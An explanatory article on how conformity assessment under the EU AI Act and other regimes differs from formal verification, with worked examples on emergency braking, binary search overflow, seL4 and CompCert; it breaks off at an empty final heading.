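# Conformity assessment and formal verification of AI products before release: what can be proven and what must be tested

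## What is the difference between assessing a product and proving it correct?

Conformity assessment shows whether a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. Makers of toys, lifts and medical devices have long gone through it before selling in the European Union, and the EU's AI Act extends it to certain AI products. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system, as modelled, satisfies an exactly stated specification for every input the specification covers. It comes from logic and computer science, and engineers use it on chip designs and safety-critical software. An assessment can cover almost anything about a product, including its maker's record-keeping, but many of its conclusions rest on samples and judgement. A proof is exhaustive, but only for the cases included in its specification.

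### Who assesses, and how

The vocabulary of assessment comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard by ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies. An assessor can examine a product, a design, a person, a company or a claim. *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report from Europe's standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, applies this vocabulary to AI. It repeats the ISO/IEC definition of a requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated" and adds that a requirement may be detailed or general, so "The brakes shall be safe" would qualify. A demonstration that a product fails its requirements is still a conformity assessment.

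Several activities go under the name. For a car with automatic brakes they might look like this:

- Testing: a laboratory drives the car at a dummy on a track, by a fixed procedure, and records where it stops.
- Inspection: an expert examines the car or its drawings and judges whether, say, mud could cover the camera.
- Audit: an assessor goes through records and talks to staff to find out whether the company really follows the development process it has written down.
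- Certification: an independent body puts its name to the result.
- Accreditation: an authority attests that the laboratory or certification body is competent to do its job. This is a check on the checkers, and the car itself plays no part in it.

There is a technical reason for audits. According to CEN-CENELEC, European assessors of medical devices used to insist on examining a maker's whole quality system whenever a device contained software. They reasoned that "it is impossible to test software exhaustively", so checks on the finished device could not give enough assurance, and they had to look at how the maker developed the software and followed it up after sale.

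ISO and IEC classify assessments by the assessor's interest in the product. In a first-party assessment, the maker checks its own product, either directly or through a hired consultant who works under its control. A second-party assessor has a user's interest in the product, as a buyer, a consumer organisation or even a regulator acting to protect consumers does. A third-party assessor is independent of the maker and has no user's interest in the product. A buyer therefore can't tell from the word "assessed" who did the assessing, and EU law lets the makers of many high-risk AI systems assess their own products.

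### Specifications, tests and proofs

A specification is an exact statement of what a system must do, which inputs it covers and which outputs it allows. ISO/IEC's 2025 draft specification on the verification and validation of AI systems (still a draft in February 2026, when ISO/IEC registered a second final version) uses a standard notation for this:

{precondition on x} y = f(x) {postcondition on y}

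Here f is the program, x its input and y its output. The line means that whenever x satisfies the precondition, y satisfies the postcondition. A test runs f on one chosen x and checks the resulting y. Formal verification proves that the postcondition holds for every x that satisfies the precondition. A counterexample is an x that satisfies the precondition but whose y does not satisfy the postcondition. One counterexample refutes the claim, no matter how many tests the program has passed.

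Many verification tools search for a counterexample. They turn the program and the precondition into formulas, add the *negation* of the postcondition, and pass them to a solver, a program that looks for values that make all the formulas true at once. Any such values are a counterexample, and showing that none exist is a proof. The solver may do neither, so ISO/IEC (2023), a standard on formal methods for neural networks, also allows for an inconclusive result. A proof is reliable only if the tool is sound, meaning that whatever it reports as proven is true.

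An automatic emergency braking system makes this concrete. Sensors watch the road, software estimates the distance to whatever is ahead, and the software commands the brakes. Here are two claims that a maker might want to make about it:

1. The car brakes in time for pedestrians.
2. For every speed and distance in this range, the computed braking command is at least this strong.

An assessor can assess the claim about pedestrians. Nobody can prove it as it stands, because it has no exact meaning yet. The claim about the command is open to proof once "this strong" has a formula behind it, which takes a little school physics. A car at speed v whose brakes need τ seconds to bite travels vτ metres in that time, and then another v²/2b metres while it slows at a rate b. To stop within a distance d it needs

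b ≥ v² / (2(d − vτ)).

At 50 km/h, with 20 metres to go and a delay of 0.3 seconds, the formula gives about 6.1 m/s², which is hard braking. Writing the formula down also forces a decision about what the car should do when d is no larger than vτ, which the everyday sentence leaves unclear. In that case, the car reaches the pedestrian before the brakes take effect and no value of b is enough, so the specification needs a separate clause, presumably "brake fully".

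Now suppose that a programmer's small mistake makes the software round the distance up to the next whole metre. A tester tries every whole speed from 10 to 60 km/h at every whole distance from 5 to 60 metres, and the software passes all 2,856 tests. But at 50 km/h and 19.2 metres, it computes the command for 20 metres, which is 6.1 m/s², when the specification requires 6.4 m/s². A solver would return this pair of values, or another like it, as a counterexample. Once the programmer removes the rounding, the solver can show that no counterexamples remain. *Formal verification*, an introduction by the engineers' association IEEE, says that testing examines "a finite set of executions", while formal verification reasons over all possible behaviours, within the assumptions of the formal model.

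Proofs can also cover unlimited periods of time. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) illustrates this with a simplified car. The car starts at a position p greater than zero and must never reach zero. Its controller picks a new velocity v at least once every T seconds. If the controller may pick only velocities for which p + Tv > 0, the position stays positive until the next choice. The same argument applies at every later choice, so the car never reaches zero, however long it drives.

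Their real model has two cars speeding up and slowing down on a single straight lane. They proved that a car that keeps to certain control limits never collides with the other, however long the trip. Reaction time and braking power appear in the proof as symbols, so the result holds for any values that meet a few basic constraints. Such results can be exact. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a study of a published set of safety rules for self-driving cars, proves that if the cars are any closer than the safe following distance in those rules, a crash is possible in the model.

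### What each claim leaves out

The proof about the command leaves out most of the car. It takes the distance d as given, but if the camera misses the pedestrian, there is no d to compute with. It also covers only the command that the software sends, while the pedestrian's safety depends on how the tyres grip the road. On a wet road that allows braking at only 5 m/s², the car in the example above meets its specification and still reaches the pedestrian at about 21 km/h. One could add the road surface to the model, and then tyre wear, brake temperature and the slope of the street, but the list has no obvious end. *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning* (2017), which analyses emergency braking in a line of three cars, describes exact vehicle dynamics and braking profiles as "typically complex or unknown".

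Prebet and colleagues ran into a version of this problem entirely in software. The organisers of their case study had supplied a written description of the driving task and a simulator for training controllers, but the two did not match. The team tried to fix the mismatch, trained two controllers in the simulator, checked them against the proven limits and found many counterexamples. The theorem about the model was still true, but it did not cover these two controllers because they did not stay within the limits it required.

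Buyers care about the claim about pedestrians, but its weakness is that it rests on a sample. An assessor has to choose which pedestrians, speeds and lighting conditions to test, and that choice narrows the claim. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) carried out a full assessment of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system they had built for the purpose. They wrote a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe enough for a stated use. They kept the operating domain, the range of conditions in which the product is meant to work, as small as they could, but the process they followed still required 34 separate pieces of evidence. For the system's image-recognition part, they relied on testing rather than formal proof because testing was "substantially more mature" for networks of that kind.

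SMIRK brakes only in a simulator, so the team could support only a claim about simulated pedestrians in a narrow set of conditions. They warn that artificial images are a particularly poor source of negative examples, the scenes in which the system should not brake. A track test with a real car would be stronger in one important respect, because it includes the tyres, the wet road and the dirty lens together without anyone having to anticipate them or describe them in a formula.

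A proof covers every input in a defined set under modelled conditions, while a test covers a few chosen inputs and can do so under real conditions. Neither is a weaker form of the other, and doing more of one does not amount to doing the other.

### Neural networks

SMIRK recognises pedestrians with a neural network, and the controllers that Prebet and colleagues checked are also neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds a constant and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The results go to the next layer. A training procedure adjusts the weights, often millions of them, until the network's outputs on a large collection of examples come close to the desired answers. The weights determine whether the network outputs "pedestrian"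 or "no pedestrian" for an image, and no line of code states the rule it follows.

This breaks the usual path in which an engineer writes a requirement, a programmer writes code to meet it, a reviewer traces the code back to the requirement, and a tester checks that every branch has run. With a network, a collection of example images largely takes the place of the written requirement, and a reviewer learns very little from reading the weights. Passing a test on one image is also weak evidence that the network will handle a nearly identical one, because slight deviations in the input can make AI systems unstable, according to the ISO/IEC draft. Borg and colleagues conclude that conventional safety standards are "not fully applicable" to systems with such components.

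Proof is still possible in principle. A trained network is a function with known weights, so it can take the place of f in the notation above. How well that works depends on the size and kind of the network. The precondition is probably the harder problem. For the braking command it was a range of speeds and distances, but nobody has written down a formula that determines which of all possible pixel grids show a pedestrian.

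### Two meanings of "verification"

The word "verification" causes confusion because quality managers and logicians use it in different senses. In quality management, it means confirming by objective evidence that a product fulfils its requirements. The glossary entry *verification* from NIST, the US standards institute, takes this sense from the 2015 edition of the quality vocabulary ISO 9000, which ISO's *Quality management* (2026) has since replaced. Many kinds of check can provide the evidence. NIST's *Verification*, from a lexicon for forensic scientists, mentions alternative calculations, comparison with an older design, tests, and document review. NIST defines the mathematical sense separately under *formal verification*, which requires mathematical reasoning and proofs. But the word "verification" alone can also have the mathematical sense. A glossary by the software vendor Squoring,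 which collects definitions from several standards, includes one from software engineering that defines it as "formal proof of program correctness".

Writers on AI law mostly use "verification" in the quality manager's sense. Under the AI Act's self-assessment procedure, which the Spanish supervisory agency AESIA (2025) reproduces in its guide, the provider (the company that puts the product on the market under its own name) "verifies" that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, offer a path from legal requirements to "technical verification" and divide the activities along it into organisational controls and tests. This usage is correct, but it becomes confusing when writers add "formal". The compliance website AgentCertified calls conformity assessment "the formal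 verification step" before sale, and the software vendor Openlayer describes it as the formal process that "proves" that a system meets the Act. "Formal" here means official. AgentCertified describes a review of documents and test results that involves no mathematical proof.

Both senses of verification differ from validation, which checks that a product does what its users need rather than what its specification says. In SEBoK, an online handbook of systems engineering, *Verification (glossary)* gives the usual slogan for verification, "the system was built right", and *Validation (glossary)* gives the counterpart, "the right system was built". The claim about the braking command shows that a product can pass verification and fail validation. The claim only sets a minimum strength for the command, so a car that brakes with full force whenever it moves satisfies it at every speed and distance.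 The proof would be short, but nobody could drive the car. The fault is in the specification, so a more careful proof from the same specification would not reveal it. Finding it requires testing the car on a road, or at least showing it to a driver.

Carmakers distinguish verification from validation slightly differently. ISO 21448 is an automotive standard for hazards that arise even when nothing in the car has broken down, such as a camera that works as designed but fails to detect a pedestrian. In the process Borg and colleagues describe, based on this standard, verification means testing the car against hazardous situations its developers already know about. Validation means searching for situations they have not thought of and adding each one they find to the list of known hazards. The search stops when the developers judge the remaining risk small enough.

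## What must a maker show before an AI product may be sold?

Makers of most AI products do not have to show anything before selling them. In the European Union, a maker can sell a program that sorts holiday photographs without an assessment, a technical file or a registration. While preparing the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements under it, and it still gives that figure in its questions and answers about the Act (European Commission, 2025).

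For the other products, what a maker must show depends on who decides whether the product may be sold. In the United States, a carmaker itself declares that its cars meet federal safety standards, while a government agency rules on the riskier medical devices. In Europe, a national authority approves each new type of car, and the riskier medical devices need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU state has designated to assess products before sale. The AI Act mixes these routes, but for most of the uses it lists as high-risk, the maker assesses its own system.

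Some products are illegal even though nobody inspects them beforehand. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to ban, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A general image generator falls under the ban if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the maker has not built in adequate safeguards. The maker has to judge for itself, before release, whether its safeguards are adequate.

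### How a system becomes high-risk

An AI system can enter the high-risk class through its use or through the product it belongs to.

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, policing, migration, and courts and elections. A program that ranks job applications is on the list. Article 6 exempts systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task, so a program that only converts CVs to a common layout is probably exempt. The provider decides whether its own system qualifies, documents the decision and enters the system in an EU database. The Commission wanted to drop the database entry. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, lists the EU's data protection authorities, the consumer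 organisation BEUC and a European doctors' committee among the opponents. The final amendment kept the entry but shortened the form.

An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires a third-party assessment of the product. The 2026 amendment narrows the term "safety component" to exclude software that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. In a lift, the term would presumably cover software that detects a person in the doorway, but not software that predicts which floor to wait at.

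Annex I of the AI Act has two parts. The Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A, such as toys, lifts and medical devices. For products in Section B, such as cars, aircraft and trains, the requirements take effect only once lawmakers write them into the law for that sector. The emergency braking system discussed earlier is a safety component, but its maker needs approval under vehicle law instead of following the AI Act's procedure.

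### What the Act requires

Every high-risk system that the Act covers directly must meet the same seven articles:

- Article 9: the provider runs a risk management process, tests the system and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
- Article 10: the data for training and testing are relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible.
- Article 11: a technical file demonstrates that the system complies.
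- Article 12: the system keeps logs automatically.
- Article 13: the instructions tell the buyer what the system can and cannot do.
- Article 14: people can oversee the system and override it.
- Article 15: the system is accurate, robust and secure enough.

The European Commission's online text of *Article 9* requires the provider to test before sale "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds that are appropriate to the intended purpose". The provider therefore can't run the tests first and then choose the pass mark. But the provider still sets the pass mark, and the Act does not specify which metrics or thresholds are appropriate. The maker of the CV-ranking program could require it to agree with a panel of recruiters on at least 90% of applications, or on 75%, or could measure how often qualified applicants from one group drop out.

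Article 15 likewise requires an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" over the system's whole life but sets no minimum. The provider must state the accuracy figures in the instructions. The article covers exam marking, border control and software that reads X-rays, and no single error rate would make sense for all of them. Lawmakers left the detail to harmonised standards, the European technical standards made at the Commission's request, and these are late.

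None of the seven articles requires a proof, and the phrase "probabilistic thresholds" suggests that some failures are acceptable. A threshold of 99% allows failure in one case out of a hundred, whereas a proof rules out failure for all the inputs it covers. A provider may include a proof in its technical file, and for a small component with an exact task it could be the best evidence. The provider would still need test results for the whole system.

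### Who checks the file

The procedure centres on the technical file, which describes the system's purpose, design, data and oversight measures and contains the test reports and chosen metrics. Under the 2026 amendment, small and mid-sized companies may use a simplified form.

For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, the provider then assesses its own system. The European Commission's online text of *Article 43* prescribes "internal control" for these areas, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines the technical file to see whether the AI system meets the requirements, and checks that the development process and the plan for monitoring the product after sale match the file. None of these steps requires anyone to run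 the system. Testing takes place during development, and the assessment relies on the written results.

The exception is biometric systems, which include those that identify people remotely, sort them into categories by their bodily features, or recognise emotions. According to *Article 43*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a provider that has fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission can choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body. Any other provider of such a system must use a notified body. If the buyer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, a public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

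Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the provider's quality management system, keeps it under surveillance afterwards, and examines the technical file. Most of this work is reading, but it is a stronger check than internal control because the notified body can demand further tests and must run its own if the provider's do not satisfy it. It can also get access to the training data and, when other means have failed, to the trained model.

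A product under Section A goes through the procedure in its own product law, with the AI requirements added. Its AI is high-risk only if that law requires a third-party assessment, but some product laws let a maker skip the assessment if it follows harmonised standards. The European Union's amendment keeps this exemption for products with high-risk AI, provided the maker also applies harmonised standards, or the Commission's equivalent specifications, for all of the AI requirements.

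After a successful assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, taking responsibility for the system, and must keep the declaration available to the authorities for ten years. It then applies the CE marking, in digital form if the product is only software. The marking is the provider's own statement, and no authority awards it. If a notified body took part in the procedure, its identification number appears next to the marking, so buyers can see that an outside body was involved. Providers of Annex III systems must also register them in the EU database before sale. The public cannot see entries for policing and migration systems, and critical infrastructure systems go into national registers instead.

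### When the rules start to apply

None of this binds a maker yet. The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amendment moved them to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

The official reason for the delay is that standards were missing, as were many of the national authorities and assessment bodies. According to Niestadt's briefing, telecoms companies wanted an even longer delay, until a year after the standards are in place, while BEUC objected to postponement. The Commission had proposed to start the duties once it could confirm that standards or other aids were available. The technology lobby CCIA Europe asked for fixed dates, and the final law has them. The Commission estimated that the delay would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. It made no separate impact assessment because it considered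 the amendments technical.

Compliance is difficult without standards when the law requires only what is "appropriate". The delay also lets more systems avoid assessment under a transitional rule. A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the relevant date may keep selling that model without assessment until it significantly changes the design. A CV-ranking program that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore avoid assessment for years. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

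The amendment treats machinery differently from medical devices by moving it from Section A to Section B. The maker of an AI-controlled saw will have to follow only the Machinery Regulation, to which the Commission must add AI requirements that apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's own requirements and offer a consistent level of protection. How much the requirements will change in substance depends on a text that the Commission still has to adopt.

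Medical devices stay in Section A. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, says that the AI Act's requirements still apply directly to these devices and that a single integrated assessment covers both the Act and medical device law. Existing notified bodies for devices may assess the AI requirements for now if they meet conditions on competence and independence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

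This may change, because a separate Commission proposal of December 2025 would move medical devices to Section B too, according to *AI in Medicine* from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard. The devices would no longer face the AI Act's high-risk requirements, although the Commission could bring some back through later acts. The European Parliament's public health committee has largely kept the proposal, as the professional society RAPS reports in *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. A maker of diagnostic software preparing for August 2028 therefore cannot be sure which law will contain its duties.

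### What an assessor can check on the system itself

The Act's requirements are so general that somebody has to turn them into things an assessor can do. Buscemi and colleagues did this in December 2025. They grouped the duties under 11 headings, split them into 48 smaller requirements and attached 66 verification activities. They marked each activity as a test, meaning an empirical evaluation of how the system behaves, or as a control, which is a check on a process, safeguard or document. They also marked what it targets: the data, the model, the company's processes or the final product. Counting their entries gives this picture:

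| Requirement | Tests | Controls | Controls that target the final product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| Robustness and safety | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Privacy and data governance | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Transparency | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Fairness | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Society and environment | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Accountability | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Quality management | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Risk management | 1 | 8 | 1 |
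| Technical documentation | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Record-keeping | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 13 | 53 | 19 |

Only 13 of the 66 activities are tests. Five of these, including stress tests, fault injection and mock attacks, concern robustness and safety. Fairness tests check for gaps in the data and compare results across protected groups. An assessor checks quality management by reading the quality policy, controlled documents and internal audit records, not by testing the product.

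The label "control" makes some duties look more like paperwork than they are. Human oversight has no tests, but one of its controls is to confirm that an operator can take over at any time, which an assessor could do by trying it on the system. An assessor could also use the system to check for the notice that tells users they are dealing with an AI. The remaining 34 controls, a little over half of all the activities, concern only data, models or processes.

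The label "test" misleads in the other direction. For the stress-testing entry, the assessor checks whether the system has been exposed to extreme loads, and for the mock-attack entry, whether anyone carries out such attacks. An assessor can do both by reading a report. Much of the evidence about behaviour is therefore second-hand by the time somebody judges conformity. The judgement then depends heavily on whoever ran the original tests, and in a self-assessment the same company runs the tests and judges the results.

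No activity requires a proof. ISO/IEC's standard on formal methods for neural networks is among the references for three activities, including the step where the company decides whether its system is high-risk.

The mapping is one research group's reading of the law, and the group presents it as neither exhaustive nor binding. The number of entries is also a poor measure of effort, since a single robustness testing campaign can take longer than a dozen document checks. More importantly, Buscemi and colleagues deliberately left out industry-specific standards, such as those on functional safety for cars and risk management for medical devices, which would presumably add a good deal of testing.

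They tried the mapping on software that the Swedish truck maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks inside vehicles. Testers flooded early models with simulated network traffic and fed the system artificial attacks. Other items in the mapping are still only planned, such as a display that will show the driver when the detector is active. Trucks come under Section B of Annex I, so most of the duties would probably not apply to Scania directly, and the case is best read as a trial of the method.

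### The United States and China

The United States has no general counterpart to this procedure. What a maker must show depends on the product, and the requirements for medical devices and cars are at opposite ends of the range.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has three main routes for medical devices. Most AI devices have come through 510(k), named after a section of the law. The maker names a device already on the market, the predicate, and shows "substantial equivalence" to it. The new device must have the same intended use. If its technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the data must show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The strength of the result therefore depends on the predicate, which may itself have entered the market by comparison with an older device. Small differences can add up along such a chain.

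If a device with low or moderate risk has no predicate, its maker can file a De Novo request. If the FDA grants the request, it creates a new device class with its own conditions, and later makers can use the device as their predicate. High-risk devices need premarket approval, so their makers must give "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness, usually with clinical trials.

IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a doctor reading them, took the De Novo route in 2018. Before the trial, the researchers set thresholds requiring the software to detect more than 85% of patients with the disease and clear more than 82.5% of those without it. In 819 patients, it reached 87.2% and 90.7%. Article 9 of the AI Act describes roughly the same process, but in this case a government agency reviewed the evidence and could refuse to allow the sale.

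Under American law, car manufacturers themselves certify that each vehicle meets the federal motor vehicle safety standards and put a label on it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve cars before sale, but it buys and tests some afterwards and can order a recall. Many of the standards consist of exact physical tests, which leave manufacturers little room to argue about what is "appropriate". For example, the automatic emergency braking standard, as issued by NHTSA in 2024, requires a car to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 miles per hour under set conditions. But manufacturers certify only against existing standards, and there may be none for a new software function.

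In China, the state makes the final decision on whether a generative AI service, such as a chatbot, may be offered to the public. Since August 2023, a provider whose service could influence public opinion has had to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The provider submits its test questions and results, and officials also put questions to the service themselves. In practice, this filing works much like a licence.

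The technical rules behind the filing set numerical thresholds, which the AI Act lacks. A 2024 document from China's cybersecurity standards committee requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 types of risk, with political content listed first. The provider draws at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Anyone can check a result against these thresholds, but they mostly measure whether the service avoids forbidden content, so a chatbot could pass and still give users poor tax advice.

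## What can be proven about ordinary software, and what does the proof leave out?

Most of an AI product is ordinary code. In a program that ranks job applications, a neural network may compute the scores, but conventional code opens the uploaded CV, checks who may see it, keeps the logs and displays the list. Each instruction in that code has a defined effect, so a proof can start from the code itself. Engineers have produced such proofs for operating systems, compilers, and the software in aircraft and trains, and their record gives a fairly precise idea of how much a proof can guarantee in a product.

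### From one line of code to binary search

Here is about the smallest program that can have a specification:

{x ≥ 0} y := x + 1 {y > 0}

The program in the middle adds one to x and stores the result in y. We can prove the claim by replacing y with x + 1 in the postcondition, which gives x + 1 > 0, and checking that this follows from x ≥ 0. It does, so the proof covers infinitely many values of x at once.

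On many computers the claim is false. A common 32-bit format for whole numbers has a largest value of 2,147,483,647. If x has that value, adding one in the programming language Java wraps around to the format's smallest value, −2,147,483,648. The algebra is correct for mathematical integers, which have no largest value. The claim becomes true again if the precondition also excludes the largest value, but then all the code that uses this line has to respect that limit, which requires a separate proof.

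A well-known proof had the same flaw for two decades. Binary search finds a value in a sorted list by looking at the middle entry, discarding the half that cannot contain the value, and repeating. Jon Bentley proved a version correct in his 1986 book *Programming Pearls* and then tested it. The usual proof relies on an invariant, a statement that is true each time the program repeats its loop. Here the invariant is that if the value is in the list, it lies between the positions low and high. This is true at the start, when low and high are the two ends of the list, and it remains true when the program discards the correct half. The range gets shorter each time, so the program must stop. The proof depends on the middle position lying between low and high, as the average of the two always does.

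The code computed that average as (low + high) / 2. With low at 1.2 billion and high at 1.5 billion, the sum does not fit into 32 bits. The computer gets about −1.59 billion instead and looks for the middle of the list at position −797 million. Writing low + (high − low) / 2 avoids the overflow. Bloch (2006) reported in *Extra, Extra* that he had put the same bug into Java's standard library, where it went unnoticed for about nine years until it broke somebody's program. The bug appears only with lists of roughly a billion entries, which were inconceivable in the 1980s. Bloch's fix for C took two attempts, because the first relied on behaviour that the C standard does not guarantee.

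The case only partly supports Bloch's conclusion that programmers have to test a program even after proving it correct. Bentley did test his program, but the tests missed the bug because nobody tried a list long enough to trigger it. The proof用 relied on an inaccurate model of the computer. A proof about 32-bit integers would have failed at the line with the bug, so a better model would have helped at least as much as more tests.

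### A kernel and a compiler

The proof of seL4, an operating system kernel, shows what it takes to get such details right across a whole program. The kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so an error in it can break everything that runs on top. seL4 is deliberately small, with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code (instructions for the processor). In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that the C code does only what its specification allows.

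The team worked with three descriptions of the kernel. An abstract specification defines the effect of each request that a program can make, an executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C code is the version that runs. The proof shows that every step the C code can take has a corresponding step in the executable specification, and that every step in the executable specification has a corresponding step in the abstract one. It covers all programs that use the kernel, including faulty or malicious ones. Under the proof's assumptions, no program can crash the kernel, trap it in an endless loop or take it over through a buffer overflow, which means writing data past the end of the memory set aside for it.

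Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20, including nine spent on general tools and libraries. The team expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take only six person-years. The finished proof has 200,000 lines.

Student projects and an adaptation to another processor had revealed 16 defects in the C code, and the verification found another 144. It also exposed errors in the specifications. Comparing them led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one, and about half of these changes related to bugs in the algorithms or the design.

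In 2009, the proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct. The team later removed the compiler, which translates C into machine code, from this list for some processors by proving that the machine code matches the C code. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes this work together with proofs about access control and the flow of information. The developers list the remaining assumptions in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. The result no longer applies if a device that writes directly to memory overwrites the kernel, if the hardware is faulty, or if a cosmic ray changes a bit in memory. The proof that secrets do not leak covers only the channels in the hardware model, and the developers know that the model leaves out timing. A program might still learn something by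 measuring how long another one takes.

The specification itself may also be wrong. Klein and colleagues concede a cynic's point that the proof may only show that the code has "precisely the same bugs that the specification contains". They answer that the abstract specification is a third of the size of the C code and uses simpler concepts, so people can check it more easily.

The seL4 project reports that testing and use have revealed no functional defects in the verified code since 2009. Over the same period, its developers found defects in unverified versions of the kernel and minor ones in every kind of code that the proof assumes to be correct. They still run hundreds of tests for every change. Some test the hardware functions that the proof also assumes to be correct, and others check whether the kernel behaves as the developers intended, regardless of the specification, which is validation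 in the sense explained earlier.

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program does. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts it among the first major successes in verifying large software, because it is a realistic compiler that also rearranges code to make it faster. The proofs have eight times as many lines as the compiler, according to *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), a post from the makers of Dafny, a programming language for verified software.

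Outside researchers later tested a range of compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs and looks for wrong translations. According to the seL4 project, they found errors in the middle stages of every compiler they tested except CompCert, where they found none in about six years of processor time. CompCert's proof assumes that the parts that read the source text and print the result work correctly. It also guarantees nothing about the source program, so CompCert would translate the faulty binary search with its bug intact.

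### Bugs at the edges of a proof

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified distributed systems, which run on several computers that must coordinate over a network. By reading and testing the code, the team found 16 bugs, many of them serious enough to cause problems such as server crashes.

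Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, warned on a mailing list for safety engineers that that number could mislead on its own. He quoted the team's account that the bugs were in the specifications, in auxiliary tools, and in the "shim layer", a thin piece of unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system. The team had also spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the verified protocols and found none. MIT's course notes, *Study of correctness of verified systems*, mention that a specification can be too weak, for example by leaving open whether the system carries out a request at most once. Such a system might then charge a customer twice if a network fault caused a payment order to arrive twice, and the proof would still be valid.

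*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer's blog post, describes a more recent case of the same kind. The programmer fuzzed a verified version of the compression library zlib, feeding it huge numbers of random and distorted inputs, and found a buffer overflow in the runtime of Lean, the language of both the program and its proof. Every Lean program depends on this runtime, but the proof about zlib did not cover it.

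Proof tools are programs too, and they can have bugs. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) reports that Z3, a solver inside many verification tools, has had dozens of soundness bugs. Isabelle, which the seL4 team used for most of its work, reduces the risk of a false proof because a small core program checks every step, however the proof was produced. The proof assistants Rocq and Lean work the same way. For the last stage, from C to machine code, the seL4 team also relies on Z3, which it acknowledges gives less assurance than Isabelle. The team advises anyone who doubts the proof to worry about the assumptions instead, and the bugs in the distributed systems mostly support this advice.

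### Where assessors accept proofs

Aviation has the most explicit rules. Authorities in Europe and the United States accept DO-178C as a way to show that the software in an aircraft is fit for use. It relies heavily on tests derived from the requirements. Its 2011 supplement on formal methods, DO-333, lets a maker replace many of those tests with proofs. The maker must justify that the method is sound, and state and justify every assumption. If the proof is about source code, the maker must also show that the proven property still holds after compilation. For some critical flight software, Airbus has replaced unit tests, which check one small function at a time, with proofs. Makers must still test the software on the type of computer used in the aircraft, because a proof about code cannot show that the code and the hardware are compatible.

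The Common Criteria, an international scheme for assessing the security of products such as smart cards, have seven levels. At the highest, the maker must supply a formal model of the security policy and formal specifications of the product's functions and overall design, with proofs that they correspond. The scheme does not require a proof about the code, so seL4's proof goes further. The highest level also has the strictest tests. Evaluators repeat all of the maker's tests, add their own, and attack the product as a capable hacker would. Klein and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of $10,000 per line of code for the second-highest level, which would come to $87 million for seL4. They had an obvious interest in the comparison, but even a tenth of that sum would have paid for a good part of their proof.

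The European railway software standard EN 50128, which EN 50716 began to replace in 2023, highly recommends formal proof at the two highest safety levels. The best-known example is line 14 of the Paris Métro, which has run without drivers since it opened in 1998. Its engineers used the B method to develop the safety-critical software together with its proof, and dropped that software's unit tests. They still tested the assembled software against its functional requirements, on its target computers and on site.

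Airbus and the Métro's engineers therefore both gave up unit tests. A proof checks a small function against an exact requirement better than a unit test does, because it covers every input. A test of the assembled system can catch wrong assumptions about the hardware or the surroundings, which the proof can't.

### How AI has changed the cost

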